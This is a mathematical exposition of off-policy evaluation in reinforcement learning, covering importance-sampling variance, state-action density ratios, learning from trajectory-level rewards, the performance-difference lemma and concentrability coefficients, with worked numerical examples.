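It is unbiased whenever $\pi_D$ gives positive probability to every action that $\pi$ might take, and it needs no function class or model of the dynamics.

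The price is variance. If no one-step action ratio exceeds $C_A$, then $w(\tau)\le C_A^H$. A ratio's second moment never exceeds its maximum, so the variance of $w(\tau)R(\tau)$ is at most $V_{\max}^2C_A^H$, and averaging divides it by $n$. Jiang and Xie give the corresponding bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C_A^H\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

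The exponential factor, known as the curse of horizon, stays small only if the two policies are very close. For instance, if $C_A = 1 + c/H$, the factor stays below $e^c$. A learner that can choose $\pi_D$ but does not know the target policy can do no better than pick actions uniformly at random, which makes $C_A$ equal to the number of actions.

The growth also occurs outside the worst case. Suppose $\pi_D$ picks between two actions with equal probability and the target picks the first with probability 0.6, whatever the state. The one-step ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, with a second moment of 1.04. Ratios at different steps are independent, so their second moments multiply, and at $H=200$ the trajectory ratio has a second moment of about 2,550. Its median is only about 0.017. Wang (2021), in *From OPE to Uniform OPE*, explains this pattern with the central limit theorem. $\log w(\tau)$ is a sum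 of many terms, so it is roughly normal, with a mean that falls linearly in $H$ and a variance that grows linearly in $H$. Most trajectories get a weight near zero, and a few rare ones dominate the estimate.

### One state and two actions

Jiang and Xie illustrate the problem with an environment that has a single state and two actions. The logging policy picks uniformly, and the target policy always takes the first action. When $H=20$, only one of the $2^{20}$ equally likely action sequences matches the target policy, and its trajectory ratio is $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. All the others have ratio zero. With 100,000 recorded trajectories, there is a 91% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is about ten times the true return.

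Yet the data contain plenty of information. At each step about half of the trajectories take the first action and show its reward. To use this, let $\mu_h$ be the occupancy of $\pi_D$ at step $h$ and define the state-action ratio

$$w_h(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{\mu_h}\big[w_h(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big].$$

In the example, the target policy takes the first action with probability 1 and the logging policy takes it with probability ½, so the ratio for that action is 2 at every step. If the first action always earns a reward of 1, the true return is 20. Weighting rewards by $w_h$ estimates this return with a standard error of about 0.45 from 100 trajectories.

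The two ratios have a simple relation. The occupancy $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the total probability of all trajectories that pass through $(s,a)$ at step $h$. Writing each of these probabilities as $w(\tau)$ times the probability under $\pi_D$ gives

$$w_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\big[w(\tau)\mid s_h=s,\,a_h=a\big].$$

The state-action ratio is an average of trajectory ratios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. In the example, $2^{19}$ trajectories take the first action at a given step. One of them has ratio $2^{20}$ and the rest have ratio zero, so the average is 2.

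### What the state has to record

In a Markov decision process, this averaging keeps all the information needed to compute the expected return, which depends on the policy only through its occupancies. All histories that lead to the same state-action pair can therefore share one weight.

This reduction depends on different histories leading to the same state. If the example's only reward is instead 1 at the last step, given only when all 20 actions were the first action, the state must also record whether every action so far was the first action. The logging policy takes the first action at all 20 steps with probability $2^{-20}$, and the target policy does so with probability 1. The state-action ratio at the last step of this sequence is therefore 1,048,576, as large as the trajectory ratio.

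Now suppose that the environment keeps this record but the dataset omits it. An analyst would see a single state, use weights of 2, and get an estimate that converges to $2\times2^{-20}$, or about 0.000002, instead of 1. More data would not correct it. The trajectory estimator remains unbiased here because it never uses the Markov property, although it still needs an enormous dataset. It also needs correct action probabilities, and the recorded ones may be wrong if the logging policy saw something that the dataset omits. One remedy for missing information is to treat the whole history as the state, but then different histories never lead to the same state. Wang cites a 2016 result of Jiang and Li that in this general case no estimator can avoid exponential dependence on $H$.

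### Estimating the state-action ratio

The trajectory ratio contains only action probabilities, which the learner may know. The state-action ratio contains $d^\pi_h$, which depends on the unknown transition law, so the learner must estimate it.

When there are few states, the reweighting can be done one step at a time. An estimator by Xie, Ma and Wang, presented in Wang's lectures, weights the recorded transitions out of each state by the one-step ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_D(a\mid s)$ to estimate the probability of each next state under the target policy. Starting from the distribution of first states, it applies these estimated transitions repeatedly to get the state distribution at every later step. It never multiplies ratios across steps, and the number of trajectories it needs grows like $H^3$ instead of exponentially in the horizon $H$.

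Large state spaces need function approximation. The discounted occupancy satisfies a balance equation: a visit is either the start of an episode, with weight $1-\gamma$, or the successor of an earlier visit. Write $x$ for a state-action pair, $d_0$ for the distribution of the first pair under $\pi$, and $P_\pi(x'\mid x)$ for the probability that $x'$ comes next when $\pi$ picks the action. Dividing the balance equation by $\mu$ shows that the true ratio $w^\pi = d^\pi/\mu$ is a fixed point of the operator

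$$(\mathcal{B}w)(x') = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,d_0(x') + \gamma\sum_x\mu(x)\,w(x)\,P_\pi(x'\mid x)}{\mu(x')}.$$

The operator reweights the data by $w$, moves the result one step forward under $\pi$, mixes in the starting distribution and divides by $\mu$. In the original one-state example, applying it once to $w=1$ gives the correct ratios of 2 and 0.

Many earlier methods search for a ratio that satisfies the balance equation when averaged against test functions. For every function $f$, the true ratio obeys

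$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w(x)\{f(x)-\gamma f(x^+)\}\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[f(x)],$$

where $x^+$ is the recorded next state with an action drawn from $\pi$. These methods minimize the worst violation over a class of test functions, and the class must be rich enough to expose every wrong candidate. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, avoid the test functions by iterating $\mathcal{B}$ directly. Their method starts from $w^{(0)}=1$ and fits the logarithm of the ratio. In round $k$ it chooses, from a function class, the $u$ that minimizes

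$$\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{u(x_i)}\Big) - (1-\gamma)\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{d_0}[u] - \gamma\,\frac{\sum_i w^{(k)}(x_i)\,u(x_i^+)}{\sum_i w^{(k)}(x_i)},$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{d_0}$ averages over sampled first pairs. The next ratio $w^{(k+1)}$ is $e^{u}$ divided by its average over the data. The loss rewards a high $u$ at starting pairs and at successors of heavily weighted records, and penalizes a high $u$ on the data as a whole. It doesn't involve the probabilities of $\pi_D$ at all.

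With unlimited data, each round finds the member of the class closest to $\mathcal{B}w^{(k)}$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each application of the exact operator multiplies the divergence from the true ratio by at most $\gamma$, because applying the same random step to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, and both are mixed with the same starting distribution. If the class is convex and contains the true log-ratio, choosing the closest member cannot increase the divergence from the true ratio, so realizability of the ratio is enough. Fitted Q iteration needs Bellman completeness because its update is stable under the target's occupancy, but its regression averages over $\mu$.

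The finite-sample guarantee also requires coverage, a true ratio that is positive on the data, and a bounded class of log-ratios. For $D$ linear features, the statistical part of the divergence is of order $D/\big(n(1-\gamma)^2\big)$, up to logarithms. The hidden constants grow with the range of ratios the class allows, so the bound is still weak when coverage is very uneven. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) adds a correction that works with any fitted ratio. The correction replaces the fitted ratio with an increasing function of that ratio, chosen so that the balance equation holds approximately for test functions that depend only on the corrected ratio. This can repair weights that are systematically too large or small, but it cannot fix a wrong ranking of the pairs.

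### Clipping and uncovered regions

If the target policy reaches pairs with no probability under $\mu$, the full ratio does not exist. The fitted method then changes its aim. After each application of $\mathcal{B}$ it discards the singular part, the probability that has landed outside the data's reach, and does not follow it further. The resulting ratio $w_{\mathrm{cov}}$ describes the target policy up to the time $T$ at which it first meets an uncovered pair. Its average over the data is

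$$m = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w_{\mathrm{cov}}] = 1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T],$$

so $1-m$ is the share of the discounted occupancy that the data cannot describe.

For nonnegative rewards, weighting by $w_{\mathrm{cov}}$ gives a lower bound on the return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true return exceeds this bound by at most $(1-m)/(1-\gamma)$. For example, if $\gamma=0.99$ and the policy always first meets an uncovered pair after 50 steps, then $1-m$ is about 0.61, and the gap can be as large as about 61 when the return itself is at most 100. An uncovered pair can loosen the bound a lot even if it is rare, because the estimate drops everything that follows it.

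Clipping handles pairs that the data cover only thinly by capping each updated ratio at a level $b$. This limits the influence of single records but biases the ratio downward, with an average absolute bias of at most $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\max\{w_{\mathrm{cov}}-b,0\}]/(1-\gamma)$. In practice, a classifier refitted every round predicts where the updated distribution exceeds $b$ times $\mu$, a region that includes the uncovered pairs. The finite-sample theory lets $b$ grow like $\log n$ and assumes that the classifier can recognize these regions. This may be hard when states are continuous and almost every pair the target visits is missing from any finite dataset.

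### When only the total reward is recorded

So far each record has included its own reward, but many datasets contain only one number per trajectory, such as a final score. A learner can still fit a reward function $\hat r$ by least squares, matching the sum of its predictions along each trajectory to the recorded total. Let $g = \hat r - r$ be the error at a state-action pair, and let $g(\tau)=\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)$ be the sum of these errors along a trajectory $\tau$. Regression makes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[g(\tau)^2]$ small, but we want $g(\tau)$ to be small under the target policy.

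This appears to require the trajectory ratio, since errors at single steps might be large and cancel in the sum. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the state-action ratio suffices. Let $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ be the largest value of $w_h(s,a)$ over all steps and pairs. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma states that, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g(\tau)^2] \;\lesssim\; H^3\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[g(\tau)^2].$$

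The proof uses the fact that, under $\pi_D$, the past and the future are independent given the state at step $h$. If the total error over a trajectory is almost always near zero, the summed error of any past that leads to this state must nearly cancel the summed error of any future that follows it. The summed error of the past must then be almost the same for every route to the state. The errors therefore also nearly cancel for a policy that takes new routes through states $\pi_D$ visits, and the proof accounts for the change of distribution one transition at a time.

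If only the average of $g(\tau)$ matters, the factor is much smaller. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, derive the following version from *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025):

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g(\tau)]\big)^2 \;\le\; H\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[g(\tau)^2].$$

A short argument proves it. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the expected sum of $g$ from step $h$ onward under $\pi_D$, and let $v_h(s)$ be its average over the actions of $\pi_D$. Then

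$$g(\tau) = q_1(s_1,a_1) + \sum_{h=2}^{H}\big[q_h(s_h,a_h)-v_h(s_h)\big] + \sum_{h=2}^{H}\big[v_h(s_h)-\mathbb{E}[v_h(s_h)\mid s_{h-1},a_{h-1}]\big].$$

Under $\pi_D$, every term after $q_1$ has mean zero given what came before, so their mean squares, together with that of $q_1$, add up to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[g(\tau)^2]$. Under $\pi$, the terms in the last sum still have mean zero because the transition law is the same. The remaining terms are $H$ functions of single state-action pairs, and switching from $\pi_D$ to $\pi$ multiplies the root mean square of each by at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}}$. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the $H$ terms gives the factor $H$. In the one-state example, $HC_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 40, while the trajectory ratio is over a million.

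Total rewards still carry less information than step rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, Ren and Xie give an algorithm whose policy falls short of the best one by at most order $H^2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}/n}$, with $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ computed for the best policy. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $H^2/\sqrt n$ dependence, even with deterministic transitions, one state per step and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}\le2$. The noise in a single label can be of order $H$, so each of the $H$ estimated step rewards has an error of order $H/\sqrt n$, and these errors add up. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore takes order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, while the lower bound is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when the data show every reward. Both papers extend their results to data that record only which of two trajectories a person preferred.

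These results help only where $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is small. When a language model writes text, the state is usually the prompt and all the tokens (pieces of words) so far. Jia and colleagues note that the state-action ratio then essentially reduces to the trajectory ratio, since the last state contains the whole trajectory.

The label must also be a sum. For a label that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, Ren and Xie construct environments with $C_{\mathrm{sa}}\le2$ in which exactly one unknown sequence of $H$ actions succeeds, and show that any learner needs on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. At $H=20$, their bound implies that even with 100,000 trajectories, the average shortfall in the worst case is at least 0.20 out of a possible 1. Almost every label is zero, and the learner can't tell from it which step failed. With a success label at each step, the learner would soon find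 the right actions.

When a learner collects its own data, whether total rewards suffice also depends on the problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that they do when some sampling distribution would cover all the relevant policies well. They also construct a two-step problem with known dynamics and a $d$-parameter reward function where learning from totals requires exponentially many samples in $d$, while learning from step rewards requires only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

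## From error on the data to error in a policy's value

A learner who has fitted a Q function $f$ can estimate the target policy's return by averaging $f$ over the first state-action pair:

$$J_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}[f(x)],$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of the first pair when $\pi$ picks the action. The regression guarantee doesn't apply to this estimate directly, because it limits a different quantity, the squared Bellman error averaged over $\mu$. An exact identity connects the estimate to the Bellman error on the policy's own occupancy. The change-of-measure inequalities then connect that occupancy to the data.

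### The telescoping identity

Write $b_f = f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for the Bellman error of $f$. For any policy $\pi$ and any bounded function $f$,

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b_f].$$

To prove this, let $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the pairs on a trajectory of $\pi$, with rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$. Take the one-step differences $f(x_t) - r_t - \gamma f(x_{t+1})$, multiply each by $\gamma^t$ and add them up to step $T$. Each of $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_T)$ appears once with weight $\gamma^t$ and once with weight $-\gamma^t$, so these terms cancel:

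$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big[f(x_t)-r_t-\gamma f(x_{t+1})\big] = f(x_0) - \gamma^{T+1}f(x_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t.$$

As $T$ grows, the term with $\gamma^{T+1}$ vanishes because $f$ is bounded. When we take expectations, the right side becomes $J_f(\pi) - J(\pi)$. On the left, the expected difference given $x_t$ is $b_f(x_t)$, and $\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[b_f(x_t)]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b_f]/(1-\gamma)$ by the definition of the occupancy.

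The identity also follows from a change of reward. Since $f = \mathcal{T}^\pi f + b_f$, the function $f$ is the exact Q function of $\pi$ in an altered problem with reward $r + b_f$. A policy's return is its average reward over its occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$, so the returns in the two problems differ by the average of $b_f$ over that occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. Similarly, any bounded function $b$ is the Bellman error of the Q function for the reward $r+b$, so it can occur if the function class contains that Q function.

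The classical bound $\|f-Q^\pi\|_\infty \le \|b_f\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ has the same factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, but it uses the largest Bellman error over all state-action pairs. The identity uses a signed average over the pairs that $\pi$ visits, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose every trajectory starts $x_0, x_1, x_2$ and never returns to these pairs, and $f$ is correct everywhere except at $x_1$, where it is too high by 1. The Bellman error is $+1$ at $x_1$ and $-\gamma$ at $x_0$, because the target at $x_0$ includes the inflated value at $x_1$. After discounting, the contributions are $+\gamma$ from $x_1$ and $-\gamma$ from $x_0$. They sum to zero, as they should, because the estimate $J_f(\pi)$ uses only the value at $x_0$, which is correct.

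### Comparing two policies

The same argument gives a formula for the difference between two policies' returns. Write $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi$ in state $s$. For any policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any bounded $f$, Jiang and Xie state the performance-difference lemma in this general form:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\big[f(s,\pi')-f(s,\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[\mathcal{T}^\pi f - f\big] + \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\big]\Big).$$

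To prove this, we first add the first two terms. Because $f(s,\pi')$ and $f(s,a)$ have the same average under $d^{\pi'}$, they cancel, which leaves the average of $(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) - f(s,\pi)$. This is the expected value of $r + \gamma f(s',\pi) - f(s,\pi)$, which telescopes along the trajectories of $\pi'$ to $(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi')-J_f(\pi)\big)$. The last term is $(1-\gamma)\big(J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)\big)$ by the telescoping identity. Adding the two and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the result.

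With $f = Q^\pi$ both Bellman errors are zero, and the formula becomes the lemma that Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi')-V^\pi(s)\big].$$

The bracket is the gain from taking one action from $\pi'$ and then following $\pi$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and this gain is 0.05 in half the states that $\pi'$ visits and zero in the rest, the return of $\pi'$ is 0.25 higher than that of $\pi$. The average is over the states that $\pi'$ visits, even though the Q function is that of $\pi$.

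A third choice is useful when the learner wants a good policy and not just an estimate. Let $\pi_f$ be the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest $f(s,a)$ in each state. No policy can have a higher average of $f$ in any state, so the first term in the lemma is at most zero, and $\mathcal{T}^{\pi_f}f$ equals $\mathcal{T}f$. For any comparison policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi_f) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}[\mathcal{T}f-f]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}[f-\mathcal{T}f]\Big).$$

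Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use this inequality to improve on older analyses. Those analyses first bound the greedy policy's loss by $2\|f-Q^\star\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $Q^\star$ is the best policy's Q function. They then bound $f-Q^\star$ in terms of something the algorithm minimizes, which adds at least one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If every Bellman error is at most $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the older analyses bound the loss by $200\,\varepsilon$, and the inequality above bounds it by $20\,\varepsilon$.

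The inequality requires a small Bellman error on two occupancies, one of which belongs to a policy that the learner finds only after fitting $f$. A common solution, covered in a later section, is to take the worst case over all greedy policies in the class. The rest of this section is mostly about a single fixed target policy.

### One inequality at a time

Bellman residual minimization picks the function in $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest estimated mean squared Bellman error, using a second fitted function to remove the bias in that estimate. Let $b$ be the Bellman error of the function $\hat f$ that it picks, and let $w_{\max}$ be the largest ratio of $d^\pi$ to $\mu$, which is the single-policy concentrability of $\pi$. Jiang and Xie bound the error in the estimated return as follows:

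$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi)-J(\pi)| = \frac{|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b]|}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|b|}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{\|b\|_{2,d^\pi}}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{\sqrt{w_{\max}}\;\|b\|_{2,\mu}}{1-\gamma} \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{w_{\max}\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns are at most 10. If the largest ratio is 20 and the root mean squared Bellman error on the data is 0.01, the bound before the last step is $10\times\sqrt{20}\times0.01 \approx 0.447$.

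We can see where this number comes from in the earlier example with three pairs, where $\mu = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01)$ and $d^\pi = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The table shows the inequalities applied to three patterns of Bellman error, each with a root mean squared error of 0.01 on the data.

| Error in the return, or bound on it | $+0.01$ on the first pair, $-0.01$ on the others | $+0.01$ on every pair | $+0.1$ on the third pair only |
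|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identity | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| After the absolute value | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| After the square | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.447 |
| After the density ratio | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 |

**Absolute value.** Moving the absolute value inside the average stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. In the first pattern, this step alone raises the computed error from zero to 0.1. It changes nothing if $b$ has the same sign at all pairs that $\pi$ visits. Noise tends to produce errors of both signs, but the maximum over next actions produces systematic overestimates, for which this step may loosen the bound only slightly.

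**Square.** This step replaces the mean of $|b|$ with its root mean square, which is at least as large and equals the mean only if $|b|$ is constant over the occupancy. If $|b|$ is a nonzero constant on a fraction $p$ of the occupancy and zero elsewhere, the bound grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt p$. In the third pattern, $p = 0.2$ and the factor is 2.24.

**Density ratio.** This step replaces the actual location of the error with the worst possible one. The third pattern is already that worst case, so the step doesn't loosen the bound there. For the error of constant size, it loosens the bound by the full factor of $\sqrt{20}$.

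In this example, no pattern of errors reaches 0.447. With a nonzero error, all three inequalities are exact only if $b$ is constant on the pairs that $\pi$ visits and all those pairs have the maximum ratio. The second condition holds only when $d^\pi$ is $\mu$ restricted to some set and rescaled. If a policy spends all its time on a set that makes up 5% of the data, with the same relative frequencies as in the data, the ratio is 20 throughout the set. A Bellman error of 0.0447 on the set and zero elsewhere has a root mean square of 0.01 on the data and changes the return by exactly 0.447.

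The chi-squared bound is better for other occupancies. Xie and Jiang apply this bound directly to the average Bellman error, which lowers the bound in the example from 0.447 to 0.230. If we know only the two distributions and the size of the error on the data, no better bound is possible.

### What the regression step costs

The last step replaces the unknown $\|b\|_{2,\mu}$ with its guarantee. This step requires realizability and Bellman completeness, and it is often what makes the bound large. In the earlier regression example with a million candidate functions, guaranteeing a root mean squared Bellman error of 0.01 would take about 18 million records. With the example's 100,000 records, the guarantee is only 0.136, and the bound on the error in the return is 6.1, when no return exceeds 10. The actual error may be much smaller, because the guarantee covers the worst problem and the worst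 function class of that size.

The horizon enters this bound twice, through $1/(1-\gamma)$ and through $V_{\max}$. Xie and Jiang explain that researchers don't count $V_{\max}$ as error propagation, since it only sets the scale of the returns. By that convention, the bound is linear in the effective horizon. The number of records needed for an error that is a fixed fraction of $V_{\max}$ grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

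Some of the regression step's requirements come from having only one recorded next state per pair. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, also study data with two independent next states for each pair, which a simulator can provide. Half the squared difference between the two next-state values is an unbiased estimate of the variance that biases the training loss. The learner can subtract this estimate from the loss and minimize the Bellman error without completeness. They also prove that with only one next state per pair and no further assumptions, no algorithm can, in the worst case, get close to the smallest Bellman error in the class unless the number of records grows polynomially with the number of states.

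Methods that run a sequence of regressions need broader data coverage. In fitted Q evaluation, which is fitted Q iteration for a fixed target policy, each round has its own error, and the estimated return depends on the errors from different rounds at successive steps. Jiang and Xie note that the data must then cover the occupancy at each step separately, not only the discounted occupancy. The per-step ratio can be large even without distribution shift. Xie and Jiang consider a long chain of states with a single action and data drawn from $d^\pi$ itself, so the ratio of $d^\pi$ to $\mu$ is 1 everywhere. But at step $t$ the policy is in a single state, which has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ in the data, so the per-step ratio is $1/((1-\gamma)\gamma^t)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 10 at the start and about 29 at step 10.

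With an error of 0.01 per round, adding up the per-step bounds over many rounds gives about 0.62, while the bound for Bellman residual minimization is 0.1. The first bound is larger because each round's error can fall entirely on the one state that matters for that round, whereas a single function's errors on all the states must together stay within the same limit.

For greedy policies, the same steps apply to each of the two occupancies in the performance-difference bound. If the largest ratio is 20 for both, the loss is at most $2\times0.447 \approx 0.89$. For the best policy $\pi^\star$, a finite horizon and rewards between 0 and 1, Duan and colleagues give the bound $J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_f)\le 2H\sqrt{C\,\mathcal{E}(f)}$, where $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is the mean squared Bellman error averaged over the $H$ steps and $C$ is the concentrability coefficient for all policies.

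### Estimating the average error directly

Since squared losses bring in most of these inequalities, one might try to avoid them. Xie and Jiang propose a method that chooses the $f$ with the smallest value of

$$\max_{v\in\mathcal{W}}\;\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v(x_i)\Big(r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s_i',a')-f(x_i)\Big)\Big|,$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is a class of candidate density ratios. If $v$ is the true ratio $d^\pi/\mu$, the sum estimates the signed average of $\mathcal{T}f-f$ over $d^\pi$, which is the quantity in the performance-difference bound. The expression inside the sum is linear in the recorded outcome, so one next state per pair is enough for an unbiased estimate. No second function has to represent $\mathcal{T}f$.

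In the three-pair example, weighting the Bellman error by the true ratio gives 0.01 when the error is 0.01 everywhere and 0.02 when it is 0.1 on the third pair only. This method therefore ranks the first error as smaller, while the squared loss on the data is the same for both.

However, $\mathcal{W}$ must represent the density ratios of all the greedy policies that the class can produce. It is enough for each ratio to be a weighted sum of members of $\mathcal{W}$, with absolute weights that add up to at most one. This limit on the weights is less strict than it looks, because rescaling $\mathcal{W}$ doesn't change which $f$ the method picks. With a small table of states, for example, the indicator functions of single state-action pairs are enough. For large problems, a good class of ratios may be as hard to find as a complete class of value functions.

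### Coefficients that depend on the function class

The function class restricts the errors that can occur. If every function in $\mathcal{F}$ has a Bellman error that is linear in a few features, the error can't sit on a single rare pair unless the features single out that pair. Two coefficients make use of this:

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}} = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b_f^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[b_f^2]}, \qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}} = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b_f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[b_f^2]}.$$

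Functions with no Bellman error at all count as zero. The coefficient $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ is the largest factor by which the mean squared Bellman error can grow between the data and the target's occupancy. It replaces $w_{\max}$ in the density-ratio step and leaves the other steps alone. The coefficient $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ goes straight from the exact identity to the error on the data, so it also keeps the cancellation of signs and the spread of the error:

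$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{C^{\mathrm{avg}}}}{1-\gamma}\,\|b\|_{2,\mu}.$$

Since a squared mean is at most a mean square, $C^{\mathrm{avg}}\le C^{\mathrm{sq}}\le w_{\max}$.

If the Bellman error can be any function, section two's results on worst placement apply, so $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ equals the second moment $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ and $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ equals $w_{\max}$. Jiang and Xie give the second moment for both coefficients, and a footnote in Zanette's *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) gives it as an upper bound on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$. The second moment can't be an upper bound on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ in general, because in the three-pair example a Bellman error on the third pair alone grows by a factor of 20 in mean square, while the second moment is 5.28.

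Both coefficients have simple forms for linear classes. Let $\phi(x)$ be a vector of $D$ features and let $\mathcal{F}$ contain the functions $\phi(x)^\top\theta$. Under Bellman completeness $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is also linear in the features, so the Bellman error is $\phi(x)^\top u$ for some vector $u$. Define the matrices of second moments $\Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$ and $\Sigma_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi\phi^\top]$. The mean squared Bellman error is $u^\top\Sigma_\mu u$ on the data and $u^\top\Sigma_\pi u$ on the target's occupancy. Allowing every $u$ gives

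$$C^{\mathrm{sq}} \le \max_u\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_\mu u} = \lambda_{\max}\big(\Sigma_\mu^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_\pi\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1/2}\big),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The data need to vary enough in every feature direction that the target uses, but they don't have to contain the same states.

For the other coefficient, let $m = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]$ be the target's mean feature vector. The average Bellman error is $m^\top u$. Write it as the product of $\Sigma_\mu^{-1/2}m$ and $\Sigma_\mu^{1/2}u$ and apply Cauchy-Schwarz:

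$$(m^\top u)^2 \le \big(m^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}m\big)\big(u^\top\Sigma_\mu u\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}} \le m^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}m.$$

Equality holds at $u = \Sigma_\mu^{-1}m$. The data now have to cover only one direction, that of $m$.

With one indicator feature per pair, these formulas reduce to expressions in the density ratio. The matrix $\Sigma_\mu$ is diagonal with entries $\mu(x)$, and $m$ has entries $d^\pi(x)$, so the bound on $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ is $\sum_x d^\pi(x)^2/\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$. The bound on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ is the largest ratio, $\max_x d^\pi(x)/\mu(x)$.

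Some analyses instead assume that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\mu$ is not too small. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the inverse of that eigenvalue bounds both coefficients for every policy. But this bound does not depend on which state-action pairs the target policy visits. Jiang and Xie point out that with indicator features, it is at least the number of state-action pairs. In the three-pair example, it is 100.

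### Two cases where the coefficients differ

Suppose the records come from one hospital and the target policy will treat patients at another. If the state includes the hospital, the target policy visits no state in the data, so the density ratio is infinite. Suppose also that the features describe only the patient and the treatment, and have the same distribution in the data as under the target policy. Then $\Sigma_\pi = \Sigma_\mu$ and $C^{\mathrm{sq}} = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a root mean squared Bellman error of 0.01, the error in the return is at most 0.1, the same bound as with no shift.

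The function class does all the work here. Completeness requires that rewards and future features depend on the patient in the same way at both hospitals. If the second hospital has better nurses and no feature captures this, the true Q function is not linear in the features and the bound doesn't apply. The data can't reveal the problem either, because they contain no patient from the second hospital. (A later section covers function classes that are wrong in this way.)

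For the second case, take a single feature $\phi$ with values $-1$, 0 and 1. In the data, $\phi$ is 0 99% of the time and otherwise $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so its second moment is 0.01. Under the target policy, $\phi$ is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half, so its second moment is 1 and $C^{\mathrm{sq}} = 1/0.01 = 100$. But its mean under the target policy is 0, so the bound on $C^{\mathrm{avg}}$ is 0.

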